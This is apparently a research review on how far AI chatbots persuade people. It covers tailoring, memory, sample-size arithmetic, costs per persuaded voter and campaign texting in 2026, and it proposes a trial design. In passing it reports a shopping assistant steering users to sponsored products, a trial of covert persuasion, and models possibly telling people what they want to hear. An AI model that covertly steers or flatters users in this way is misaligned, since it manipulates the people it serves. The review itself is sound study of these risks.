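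*Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models tailor persuasion, includes examples of adaptation within a conversation that did not require a profile. One client mentions being a lab tech, and the model takes this as a sign of a scientific outlook and helps the client separate metaphor from reality. Another client complains that protests block traffic and bother friends, so the model stops arguing from principle and explains the practical effects of protest.

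### What to compare a tailored message with

A fair test compares a tailored message with a generic one from the same model, with the same length and the same instruction to be persuasive. If the generic message is weak, the effect of better writing will look like an effect of tailoring. Ideally, another group receives messages tailored to somebody else. If those work just as well, the fit between message and reader isn't what persuades people.

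*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) included all of these groups. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four issues, using the reader's real demographic and political details, false ones, or none. The table shows each version's persuasive effect in percentage points.

| Issue | Generic message | Correct profile | Wrong profile |
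|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On NATO, the generic message was the most persuasive, and the correctly tailored message was almost six times as persuasive as the wrongly tailored one. Without the generic group, that gap would have looked like strong evidence for tailoring. Averaged across issues, correctly tailored messages did not differ significantly from either generic or wrongly tailored ones. Each extra fact about the reader added 0.13 percentage points to the persuasive effect, which could easily be chance.

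The effect of adapting within a conversation is harder to isolate, because a chat also gives the person more material than a written message does. A cleaner test would fix a list of arguments beforehand and randomize whether the model chooses among them based on the person's replies or presents them in a set order.

To test how memory affects persuasion, researchers need two groups that have the same number of conversations with the same model. The model should receive a record of earlier conversations for only one group. Its instructions should otherwise be as similar as possible for both groups, because wording alone can change how the model behaves.

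### The 81% figure

Later papers often cite *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that tailoring increases persuasion. In the experiment, 900 people debated social and political questions for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent, compared with a human opponent without this information.

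| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% therefore combines two changes, from a human to GPT-4 and from no profile to a profile. To isolate personalization, GPT-4 with a profile must be compared with GPT-4 without one, and the odds are then about 49% higher (1.812/1.219). The article originally reported this difference as significant (P = 0.04). The *Author Correction* (2026) by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attributes that result to a calculation error and corrects the P value to 0.07, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The researchers now write that this comparison alone cannot establish a benefit from personalization.

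Odds are also easy to mistake for probabilities. An 81.2% increase in the odds raises a probability of 50% to 64.4%, and a 49% increase raises it to about 60%.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) made both mistakes. It described the figure as an 81.2% increase in the probability of persuasion with personalization, converted it to 0.33 SD, and based its sample size on that effect. Converting the 49% the same way gives 0.22 SD, which takes more than twice as many people to detect. The experiment could not have measured the benefit of tailoring anyway, because every model in it wrote tailored texts. GPT-4's tailored texts did no better than a neutral text.

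*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem. It compared AI-written and human-written ads tailored to the same personality types but included no generic ads, so the results don't show whether the tailoring helped. Participants preferred the AI's ads 51.1% of the time, which means AI matched human writers at this task.

### How much a profile helps

Hackenburg and colleagues have the most precise estimate for conversations, from their 2025 experiments in the United Kingdom. They personalized in three ways:

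- They added the participant's first rating, and the reasons the participant gave for it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine demographic and political facts.
- They gave the same information to the second model that picked the most persuasive of several candidate replies.

Across all methods, personalization added 0.43 percentage points (0.22 to 0.64), which is about 4% of a 10-point persuasive effect. No method added more than 1 percentage point in any study.

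Participants in both groups had a conversation, so their reasons could come out in the first few turns even when the model had no profile. The 0.43 pp is the effect a profile adds to that conversation. A profile might matter more for a single message, where the reader can't reply.

Argyle and colleagues tested both single messages and chats, in experiments with 1,862 people on immigration and 1,819 on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 wrote a generic message, wrote a message tailored to the participant, argued with the participant over six turns, or conducted a six-turn "motivational interview" that encouraged participants to find their own reasons to change. Most versions moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The tailored message was not clearly more persuasive than the generic one, and the interview often had the smallest effect.

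These experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 pp or more between versions, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43 pp. Tailoring adds little in both sets of results, but only the larger project could detect such a small gain.

Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarize the core argument of each text in one sentence. The summaries overlapped heavily. GPT-4 had mostly presented the same argument in different ways to different readers, which may be why tailoring made so little difference.

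In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a personalized debating bot did worse than one that made simple arguments. The best version combined personalization with fabricated statistics, so its success doesn't show that personalization works on its own.

### What happens when the profile is wrong

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured donations in two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant saw six social media posts for cancer charities and could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. Humans wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to somebody very different.

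In the first experiment, wrongly tailored posts raised the least money, and correctly tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, correctly tailored posts each received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones.

The researchers used the same AI-written posts in both experiments, so the difference must come from the new human-written posts, the new participants or chance. Ratings of the AI's posts were more consistent. In both experiments, wrong profiles lowered the ratings and correct ones didn't raise them. In the second, readers rated the posts' persuasiveness at 4.93 out of 7 with a correct profile, 4.94 with none and 4.55 with a wrong one. For AI-written appeals, a wrong profile seems to reduce persuasiveness more than a correct one increases it.

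The penalty is probably larger here than in practice, because an older, religious, right-leaning man saw posts tailored to a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman, while an assistant that misjudges someone will usually get only some details wrong. The amounts were also tiny. In the second experiment, correct tailoring beat generic tailoring by about a quarter of a cent per post, and the posts competed for the same ten cents.

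### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what personalized messages are compared with. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported that personalized messages had more influence than non-personalized ones, based on seven sub-studies with 1,788 people. But most of the sub-studies compared messages that matched the reader with messages written for a different kind of person. In the first, participants chose between an iPhone ad for extraverts and one for introverts, and extraverts tended to prefer the ad written for them. This is good evidence that the model can write for a personality type, but not that its personalized ads work better than a good generic ad. Only the last sub-study, on ads for sneakers and a weekend in Rome, included generic ads.

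The measured effect of personalization also depends on the outcome a study uses. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive a message was or how much they would pay. When each participant saw only one version of an ad or speech, matching it to the participant raised the ratings but had no significant effect on the amount people said they would pay or donate. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in experiments that varied the emotional language and personality of a chatbot asking for donations. Trust and empathy changed, but donations did not change consistently.

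Researchers also disagree about what belongs in a profile. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued that Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit because they used simple demographics instead of rich psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) replied that political attitudes are strongly shaped by party, race, age and gender, and that campaigns have these facts, unlike personality scores. They also contrasted their large randomized experiment, which measured attitude change directly, with several studies on the other side, including Matz and colleagues' and *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), which tested political ads tailored to personality. Their point about available data applies less to an assistant, since months of conversation could reveal both demographics and personality.

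The models may have tailored their messages badly. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 produced stereotyped messages because it misjudged what particular groups believe, or reduced the variety of opinion within a group such as Democrats to one typical view. They expect that better models could gain more from a profile. Old results may also not apply to new models, because the same prompt can help one model and hurt another, as Chen and colleagues found with the instruction to supply information.

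The simplest explanation is that people respond to arguments in much the same way, so tailoring them adds little. Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier research in support of this. However, the evidence on AI is still limited. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly implemented personalization.

### Five days with a personalized adviser

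None of these experiments tested memory. In a randomized trial, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared personalization based on memory with personalization based on a survey profile and with no personalization. Participants talked with an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, with a different topic each day, such as setting boundaries or showing appreciation.

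Participants first completed a survey about their personality, life events, hobbies and circumstances, taking a median of 26 minutes. For the survey group, Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the answers into a written description that the chatbot received in every session. For the memory group, the chatbot received a summary of all previous sessions, updated after each day. The control group's chatbot retained nothing. Of the 1,107 people who finished the first session, 999 finished all five, and the analysis covers 992 of them. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

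Both personalized groups rated their chatbot as more personalized than the control group did, by 0.67 SD with memory and 0.79 SD with a survey profile. In the control group, feelings of closeness to the AI rose by 0.15 points per session, and ratings of its usefulness and competence rose by 0.14 each, but neither form of personalization significantly changed where these ratings started or how fast they rose.

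The results are compatible with a modest benefit from memory. Memory added an estimated 0.03 points per session to the growth in closeness (standard error 0.03), so the 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.09. At the upper end, memory would make closeness grow 60% faster. The researchers attribute the general increase in closeness to repeated exposure, but every group used the AI, so some of the increase could reflect the changing subjects or practice answering the same questions every day.

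Personalization initially made people less willing to take advice. After the first session, the memory group scored 0.34 points below the control group on advice uptake, and the survey group scored 0.39 below. Uptake then rose in all groups, but it rose significantly faster in the survey group than in the control group. The estimates imply that by the fifth session the survey group's gap with the control group had halved to about 0.19 points, while the memory group's was still about 0.26.

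Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a chatbot that appears to know them before they have built any rapport. But in the first session the memory group's chatbot had no memories to use. It differed from the control chatbot only in its instructions on how to personalize, which the researchers acknowledge may explain the early gap. The same instructions could also explain much of the survey group's gap.

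Memory seemed to draw out more personal information. The number of feelings, experiences, opinions and facts that participants revealed in their messages rose by 0.25 per session in the memory group and by 0.16 in the control group. The memory group didn't report deeper or more intimate conversations than the control group, so they may not have noticed how much they were sharing. This analysis was exploratory, with no correction for testing many outcomes, and the difference in average counts (3.34 compared with 3.04) just missed significance.

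At the end, participants did a task in which the AI suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Neither personalized group accepted more impossible suggestions than the control group. The memory group accepted more of the plausible ones (P = 0.027), but this result was also exploratory. Memory might make people more willing to accept reasonable-sounding advice without making them gullible.

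The form of personalization also affected how people felt about asking other people for advice. After five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, but people in the survey group were not. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot that uses a large questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person.

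All of these outcomes concern advice-taking and attitudes to the AI, not political opinions. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues also varied whether the AI remembered earlier chats. Akbulut and colleagues report that memory in this trial did not affect how appealing people found the AI, but made them more likely to see it as a friend rather than a tool.

### Why interactions need so many people

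Comparing a tailored message with a generic one requires only two groups, but testing whether memory strengthens persuasion requires a two-by-two design, with persuasive and neutral chatbots that each either have memory or lack it. The neutral chatbots are needed because a remembered conversation may change people's answers even when the chatbot doesn't argue for anything, since people may like it more or think longer about their views. The result of interest is the interaction, which is the persuasive effect with memory minus the persuasive effect without it.

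Suppose N people divide equally among the four groups, and their answers have a standard deviation of σ. The main effect of persuasion compares one half of the sample with the other, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. The interaction combines four averages, each from a quarter of the sample, so its standard error is √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N, twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, it is a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction takes 4² = 16 times as many people as detecting the main effect.

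The statistician Andrew Gelman made this point in a 2018 blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, and explained the reasoning again in a 2023 post. A study with 80% power for the main effect has only about 11% power for an interaction half as large. If it does find a significant interaction in the right direction, the estimate will be at least 2.8 times the true value.

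The table gives the total number of people needed for 80% power, assuming that answers have an SD of 30 points and that earlier answers predict 70% of the variation.

| True gain from personalization (pp) | Tailored against generic, two groups | Interaction in a two-by-two design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 340 | about 1,350 |
| 2 | about 2,100 | about 8,500 |
| 1 | about 8,500 | about 33,900 |
| 0.43 | about 45,800 | about 183,000 |

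For comparison, detecting a main effect of 10 percentage points would take about 85 people. Testing whether the benefit of memory grows with repetition adds another interaction, which raises the required sample size again.

Researchers often mistakenly conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other isn't, as Data Colada, a blog on research methods, points out. In the debates by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 significantly outperformed humans with a profile but not without one. The difference between GPT-4 with and without a profile was not significant, so these results don't establish that the profile helped.

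Their corrected text still concludes that GPT-4 uses personal information more effectively than humans do, a claim about an interaction. The profile multiplied the odds of agreement by 1.49 for GPT-4 and by 0.84 for humans, a ratio of 1.76. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives that ratio a 95% interval of 1.0 to 3.1, so the claim is plausible but at the edge of statistical significance.

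### Learning which arguments work on whom

A small average gain from personalization can have two causes. People may respond so similarly that even perfect tailoring would achieve little, or they may differ a great deal while the model predicts poorly which argument suits each person. The table uses invented numbers for two arguments, each of which works better on half the population.

| Share of people who get their better argument | Average shift if the arguments move a person by 12 or 4 pp | Average shift if they move a person by 8.4 or 7.6 pp |
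|---|---|---|
| 50% (no tailoring) | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 55% | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| 75% | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| 100% | 12.0 | 8.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a gain of about 0.4 pp. That result is consistent with the first population if the model's predictions are right 55% of the time, and with the second if they are always right. A system that learned from experience could raise the gain tenfold in the first population, but in the second, tailoring has already reached its limit.

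A system would be slow to learn which argument works better on a particular person. With the answers assumed in the last section, about 16 points of random variation remain in each rating after adjusting for earlier ones. If the system tried each argument once on someone in the first population, on similar issues, and kept the one that produced the larger shift, it would choose correctly about 63% of the time. Four trials of each argument would raise this to about 75%. A deployed assistant also rarely gets ratings, so it would have to judge its success from people's replies.

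Developers are already building systems that learn in this way. *MERIT* (2026) describes an insurance-selling system that keeps a history of yearly conversations with each customer persona, an estimate of how persuadable the persona is, and a record of which concessions worked. It also builds a library of lessons from past conversations and adds the eight most relevant to the model's instructions. The same method could record which political arguments persuaded someone.

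A system can also pool what it learns across people. Hackenburg and Margetts cite an evaluation by Ben Tappin and colleagues, who tested messages in advance and used machine learning to match them to demographic and political groups. This worked better than untargeted strategies on some issues but not on others. The model that picked personalized replies in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments also learned from other people's conversations, but added less than 1 percentage point. That is evidence against large gains from pooling basic profiles, but the experiments did not use participants' own past reactions to choose arguments for them.

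To show that a system has learned something useful about individuals, researchers would first need evidence that people respond consistently, because otherwise there is nothing stable to learn. They could randomly vary the type of argument each person receives across several issues, then check whether the type that worked best on someone early on still works unusually well on that person later.

Researchers could compare the arguments the system chooses for each person with the single argument that works best overall, and with arguments it has learned to use on someone else. If people respond just as strongly to the arguments meant for someone else, the system has learned which arguments work in general, but not how to match them to individuals.

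## From one conversation to a population

To estimate the effect on an electorate from the effect of one conversation, researchers need to know how many people have the conversation, what those people would have heard otherwise, and what the other side is doing.

### The calculation

In its simplest form, the average shift across a population is

reach × uptake × (e − d) − o

Here e is how far the persuasion has moved each person who engages, measured on the day that matters, after any repetition and fading. d is the effect that any other persuasion displaced by the conversation would have had, such as an ad the person would have watched instead. o is the average shift that opponents produce in the other direction.

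Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 1.7% of them reply to its chatbot, and the chatbot produces a 10 pp shift among those who reply. If d and o are both zero, the average shift across the million is 0.017 × 10 = 0.17 pp. If the million make up a fifth of the state's voters, the statewide average is 0.034 pp. If the election is a month away and 40% of the effect lasts that long, as in the British follow-ups, the shift among the million falls to about 0.07 pp.

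Ten points is probably too high for a text exchange. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which runs AI texting for campaigns, says in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that about 10 to 20% of the people who respond exchange ten or more texts. If only those people have a conversation like those in the experiments, 1,700 to 3,400 people in the million move by 10 pp, and the average shift is 0.017 to 0.034 pp.

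These are points on an agreement scale, and far fewer people change their vote. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, the share choosing Harris differed by 3.1 percentage points between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups. If the chatbot won over 3.1% of the 17,000 people who replied, the campaign would gain about 530 supporters.

### Exposure varies more than persuasiveness

The psychologist Ben Tappin, who co-authored the 2025 British experiments, thinks researchers have focused on the wrong term in this calculation. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025), Tappin argues that widely seen content often reaches an audience tens or even hundreds of times larger than usual, while the most persuasive messages are rarely that many times more persuasive than average ones. An average message that spreads widely therefore usually has more total effect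 than a highly persuasive one with an ordinary audience.

The AI experiments fit this pattern. In the 2026 comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect was less than three times that of random online workers (12.9 percentage points against 4.7). Public health campaigns seem to follow it too. *Exposure*, a 2002 review, attributes their success or failure more to how much exposure they got than to the quality of their messages. It suggests that several large heart disease projects had inconsistent results because too few people saw enough of their material.

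Conversation does poorly by this standard because it takes so much effort from people. In the 2025 experiments, a 200-word message moved readers by about 7 pp, and a conversation moved people by about 10 pp. To match 17,000 conversations, the campaign would need only about 24,000 of its million voters to read such a message as carefully as the paid participants did.

Improvements in persuasiveness still matter, though, because Tappin's argument is about differences between pieces of content. If a new model doubles the effect of every conversation, the total effect doubles, however much exposure varies. Persuasiveness and exposure may also be linked, because people may share a convincing argument more widely or spend longer with a chatbot they find interesting.

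### The cost of a persuaded voter

Campaigns can buy exposure, which makes it possible to compare methods by price. Chen and colleagues did this in their framework for assessing persuasion risks, which the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* published in 2026. Their preprint put the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertising. The published range for chatbots is $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

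Both estimates start from the same experimental result. A three-minute video of a teacher and a chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet each raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately, but only about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. The researchers used the 5-point figure for their estimates.

Participants had to watch the video and were told to pay attention, so its effect would be smaller in real life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain if the video were a YouTube ad that viewers could not skip. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers chose 1%, because real campaigns usually have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. At 1%, the effect would be 0.05 points, or one person persuaded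 for every 2,000 views. Practitioners reported a price of $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election, so persuading one person would cost $100.

Recruiting people to talk to the chatbot through ads on Meta's platforms cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including five cents for running the model. If one conversation in 20 persuades someone, that is $74 per persuaded voter. Offering a $1 gift card reduced the cost per persuaded voter to $53. Recruiting on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, cost $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per persuaded voter.

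But Chen and colleagues discounted the ad's effect by 99% and did not discount the chatbot's. The table shows both costs recalculated with the same discount.

| Share of the experimental effect that survives | Video ad, per persuaded voter | Chatbot, per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800 to $7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340 to $530 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |

The published comparison takes the ad's cost from the top row and the chatbot's from the bottom row. There is some reason to treat them differently, since people who choose to talk with a chatbot are probably more attentive than people waiting for a video to start. But the ad is cheaper than any chatbot method if more than about 2% of its effect remains, and at the experts' median of 14% it costs about a seventh as much as the cheapest chatbot method.

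The chatbot's results probably need to be discounted somewhat too. Chen and colleagues saw from the transcripts that people recruited on Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta. They also counted a conversation even if the person wrote only one message. Of the 102 people who talked for a gift card, 73 wrote at least two messages, and counting only those people raises the cost from $53 to about $73.

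Newer models are more persuasive. In the later benchmark by Chen and colleagues, chatbots had about 1.5 times the effect of a video ad on the same tuition question. If that advantage lasted five weeks, the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter would fall to between $32 and $49, still well above $7. A "persuaded voter" in these figures means one more supporter of a tuition policy, who may not change their vote.

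The researchers concluded that chatbots do not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods, partly because traditional advertising is easier to scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade only 5,500. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the gift card offer, and fewer than 1% had a conversation of two or more messages. At that rate, showing the offer to 130 million adults would lead to 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people.

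A month of YouTube ads would reach 42 million people and, under the 1% assumption, persuade 21,000 of them. The two methods therefore have almost the same effect per person reached (0.044 and 0.05 percentage points), so the claim that advertising scales better also depends on the discount. At the experts' median, the YouTube ads would persuade 294,000 people.

### Campaign chatbots in 2026

American campaigns tried the method on a larger scale in 2026. A person usually writes the first text, and the chatbot takes over if the voter replies. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, claimed to be "personally pretty against AI", but Parsi's campaign used the chatbots anyway. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations in a day.

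Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group called Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided and invited them to question a virtual assistant that favored the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), just over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%. Tadepalli cites a midterm campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded.

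Santalucia told NPR that the response rate was higher, at about 5 to 10% of people. But Vector Political's 2.5 million texts led to only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one per hundred texts. Both figures could be right if people received several texts each. At a 5% response rate, 25,000 conversations would mean 500,000 recipients, who got an average of five texts each.

Neither reply counts nor Taylor's easy win shows whether the texts changed anyone's mind. To find out, the campaigns would have needed to withhold the texts from a random group of voters.

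They would also have needed to survey people who did not reply, because an unwanted text can do damage. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to evaluate a description of campaign outreach by either a human or an AI, meant either to inform or to persuade. People found AI outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy than human outreach, and it lowered their trust in the organization behind it. Openly persuasive outreach had similar negative effects.

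Willingness to take part was the exception, as the researchers found no clear sign that AI reduced it in either country, and persuasive intent reduced it only in Britain. This weakens the idea that few people take part because they dislike AI, although people may respond differently to a real text message than they say they would to an imagined conversation.

The damage to trust could matter more. In the example of a million texted voters, 983,000 never reply. If the text moves each of them 0.17 pp away from the campaign, it cancels everything the chatbot gains among those who reply. An experiment that includes only people who talk with the chatbot would miss this loss.

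### What election results can reveal

Several researchers and commentators expect AI persuasion to have little effect outside experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the bottleneck. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming relatively little political news and that it will remain difficult to change public opinion durably at scale. It predicts that AI will matter more by making propaganda and surveillance easier for groups with few resources, and by letting states build their preferred narratives into the models.

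Tadepalli goes further and argues from the 2026 election results that persuasion in the laboratory does not carry over to elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, with Republicans spending about 90% of it. If the ads had worked, Tadepalli reasons, Republicans should have done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

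An effect as small as 0.17 points would be hard to detect in polls or election results. Even with a random group of untexted voters for comparison, detecting a change that small in a candidate's share of support would take about 1.4 million survey responses per group, more than the number of people the campaign texted. An election counts every vote, but nobody knows what the count would have been without the texts. That count is usually estimated with a forecast from polls, and the polls' error in 2026 was more than 20 times the effect.

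The ads' effect could have been larger and still gone undetected. If Republicans spent $168 million and each persuaded voter cost $100, they persuaded about 1.7 million people, or 1.7% of an electorate of 100 million. A polling error of several points in the other direction could easily hide an effect of that size. Polls taken after people had seen the ads would also already include part of the effect. The ads are also weak evidence about chatbots, because they were videos, even if they were made with AI.

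Tadepalli's other main example is foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject drew much engagement from real audiences, and many had the model reply to their own posts because nobody else did. These operations failed to reach people, so they show how hard it is to gain an audience but provide no evidence about what would have happened in a long conversation.

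The 2026 results are evidence against very large effects. If AI messaging could move a whole electorate by 10 points, the party that did 90% of the spending would be unlikely to fall four points short of its polls. But a 10-point shift among paid participants does not imply a 10-point shift in an election. Even if every conversation is as persuasive as the experiments suggest, the calculation predicts no visible swing at 1 or 2% uptake, which matches what Tadepalli observed.

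### People who already use an assistant

The argument about attention applies to campaigns that have to interrupt people, and much less to assistants that people open on their own. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users across six leading chatbots in March 2025, and use has grown a lot since.

An AI assistant that people already use for shopping can have a large influence on what they choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, nearly three times as many people chose a sponsored product when a shopping assistant was told to promote those products as when a search page only gave them better placement. When the researchers labeled the sponsored products and warned people about the promotion, 55.5% still chose one.

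An assistant may also influence political views without being told to persuade. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed some of 65 policy proposals, on an assigned topic such as tax reform or chatbot design, and the rest chatted about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the participants who had one said it had changed their views.

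Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for general political questions and 1.30 for questions about AI. These averages ignore direction, so they include the random differences that appear whenever people answer the same question twice. Random error with a standard deviation of about 0.83 in each rating would alone produce an average change of 0.94. The comparison with the travel group is better evidence. It showed a significant effect, but a modest one compared with the effects of models told to persuade.

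To judge whether this influence was desirable, Hewitt and colleagues compared it with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. Proposals that gained support in those polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations, while the travel group showed no such pattern. Unlike the deliberative polls, however, the AI conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The researchers suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear.

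An earlier experiment, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, detected no effect when models discussed an issue in their default way. Both results can be right, because the average shift toward one political side can be close to zero if a model informs people who then move in different directions, or if support rises for some proposals and falls for others.

The table compares routes to influence, using invented numbers for a single issue over one month.

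| Route | Reach | Uptake | Shift in each engaged person (pp) | Average shift (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign texts with a persuasive chatbot | 20% | 1.7% | 10 | 0.03 |
| Popular assistant with a slight slant | 50% | 5% | 1 | 0.03 |
| Popular assistant told to persuade | 50% | 5% | 10 | 0.25 |

Uptake for an assistant is the share of users who bring up the issue. An uptake of 5% is a generous assumption for a single policy, but at that level a slight slant has as much effect as the texting campaign, with no recruitment costs. As a rough check, Kalla's eight-week trial of covert persuasion found an average shift of about 1 pp across all users. If half the electorate used such an assistant, the average shift across the electorate would be 0.5 pp, although Kalla's estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

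Users who switch assistants may still encounter the same slant. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences in how the six models moved opinion. If the models do push in the same direction, their effects add up across companies. But only about 43 people discussed each of the 12 topics with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

Campaigns can also try to influence what assistants say. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advised candidates to state their positions on issues more clearly online, because chatbots draw on campaign websites and party platforms. The chatbots also often cited YouTube clips of old interviews. A campaign that follows this advice can reach people who have asked a chatbot about an issue, without first persuading them to answer a text.

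### Opponents and alternatives

In an election, the other side can use the same tools. If two campaigns text the same million voters and each moves 1.7% of them by 10 pp in opposite directions, the average shift is zero, even though up to 34,000 people have changed their views. If one campaign texts all of them and the other only 400,000, the average shift is about 0.10 pp. Republicans seem to have adopted campaign AI faster, according to NPR and Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), so the effects need not cancel. But Republicans are not the only ones using it, since the texts in Wisconsin and West Virginia supported a liberal and a Democrat.

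The result can change even more depending on what the AI displaces. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI moved people by 12.8 pp compared with a neutral chat and by 5.9 pp more than professional canvassers did. A campaign that replaces its canvassers with AI gains only 5.9 pp per conversation, plus whatever it gains from talking with more people. If the AI instead replaces an opposing canvasser who would have moved the person 6.9 pp the other way, the net effect is 19.7 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues say that estimating the effect on society from their results requires knowing how often AI displaces other persuasion, and for whom.

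The same comparison determines whether the influence does harm. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin likens a chatbot to a drug, whose measured effect depends on the alternative it is compared with. Tappin argues that to measure chatbots' effect on society, researchers should compare them with whatever people would otherwise have been doing. Suppose an assistant gets 90% of its political facts right. Someone who switches to it from posts that were right 70% of the time becomes better informed, while someone who switches from a newspaper that was right 98% of the time becomes worse informed, even if both have the same conversation with it.

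## Designing a trial of repeated, personalized persuasion

The least certain term in the population calculation is e, the shift that remains in each engaged person after any repetition and fading. To estimate it, researchers would have to randomize how many persuasive conversations people have about the same issue. Kirk and colleagues came close, but they did not randomize whether people had a single session or a month of them.

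### The groups

A trial to fill this gap could run for twelve weeks, with every participant having one 20-minute chatbot session a week. Each participant gets one policy issue at the start. In some weeks the chatbot argues about that issue, and in the others it chats about something neutral, such as travel or cooking. The table shows one way to divide 10,000 recruits.

| Group | Weeks with a persuasive session | People recruited |
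|---|---|---|
| Twelve sessions | 1 to 12 | 2,400 |
| Four sessions, spread out | 3, 6, 9 and 12 | 1,200 |
| Four sessions, close together | 9, 10, 11 and 12 | 1,200 |
| One session | 12 | 2,400 |
| No persuasion | none | 800 |
| Choice | whenever the participant agrees to discuss the issue | 2,000 |

Most of the one-session group's pay is for neutral chats, which the trial needs. Without them, the group would also know the chatbot less well, answer fewer surveys and have fewer chances to quit than the twelve-session group, and any of these could explain a difference between the groups' results.

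Every fixed schedule of persuasion ends in week 12, so the last argument is equally recent for each group at the final rating. If the one-session group had its session in week 1, much of the effect would fade before the final rating, and repetition would look more powerful than it is.

Within each group, software randomly assigns people in equal numbers to a chatbot with no personalization, one with a profile of the person, or one with memory. Everyone fills in the profile questionnaire, because answering questions about oneself for half an hour might affect opinions. All three chatbots get the same instruction to adapt to the person, because a difference in instructions may have distorted the first session in the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues.

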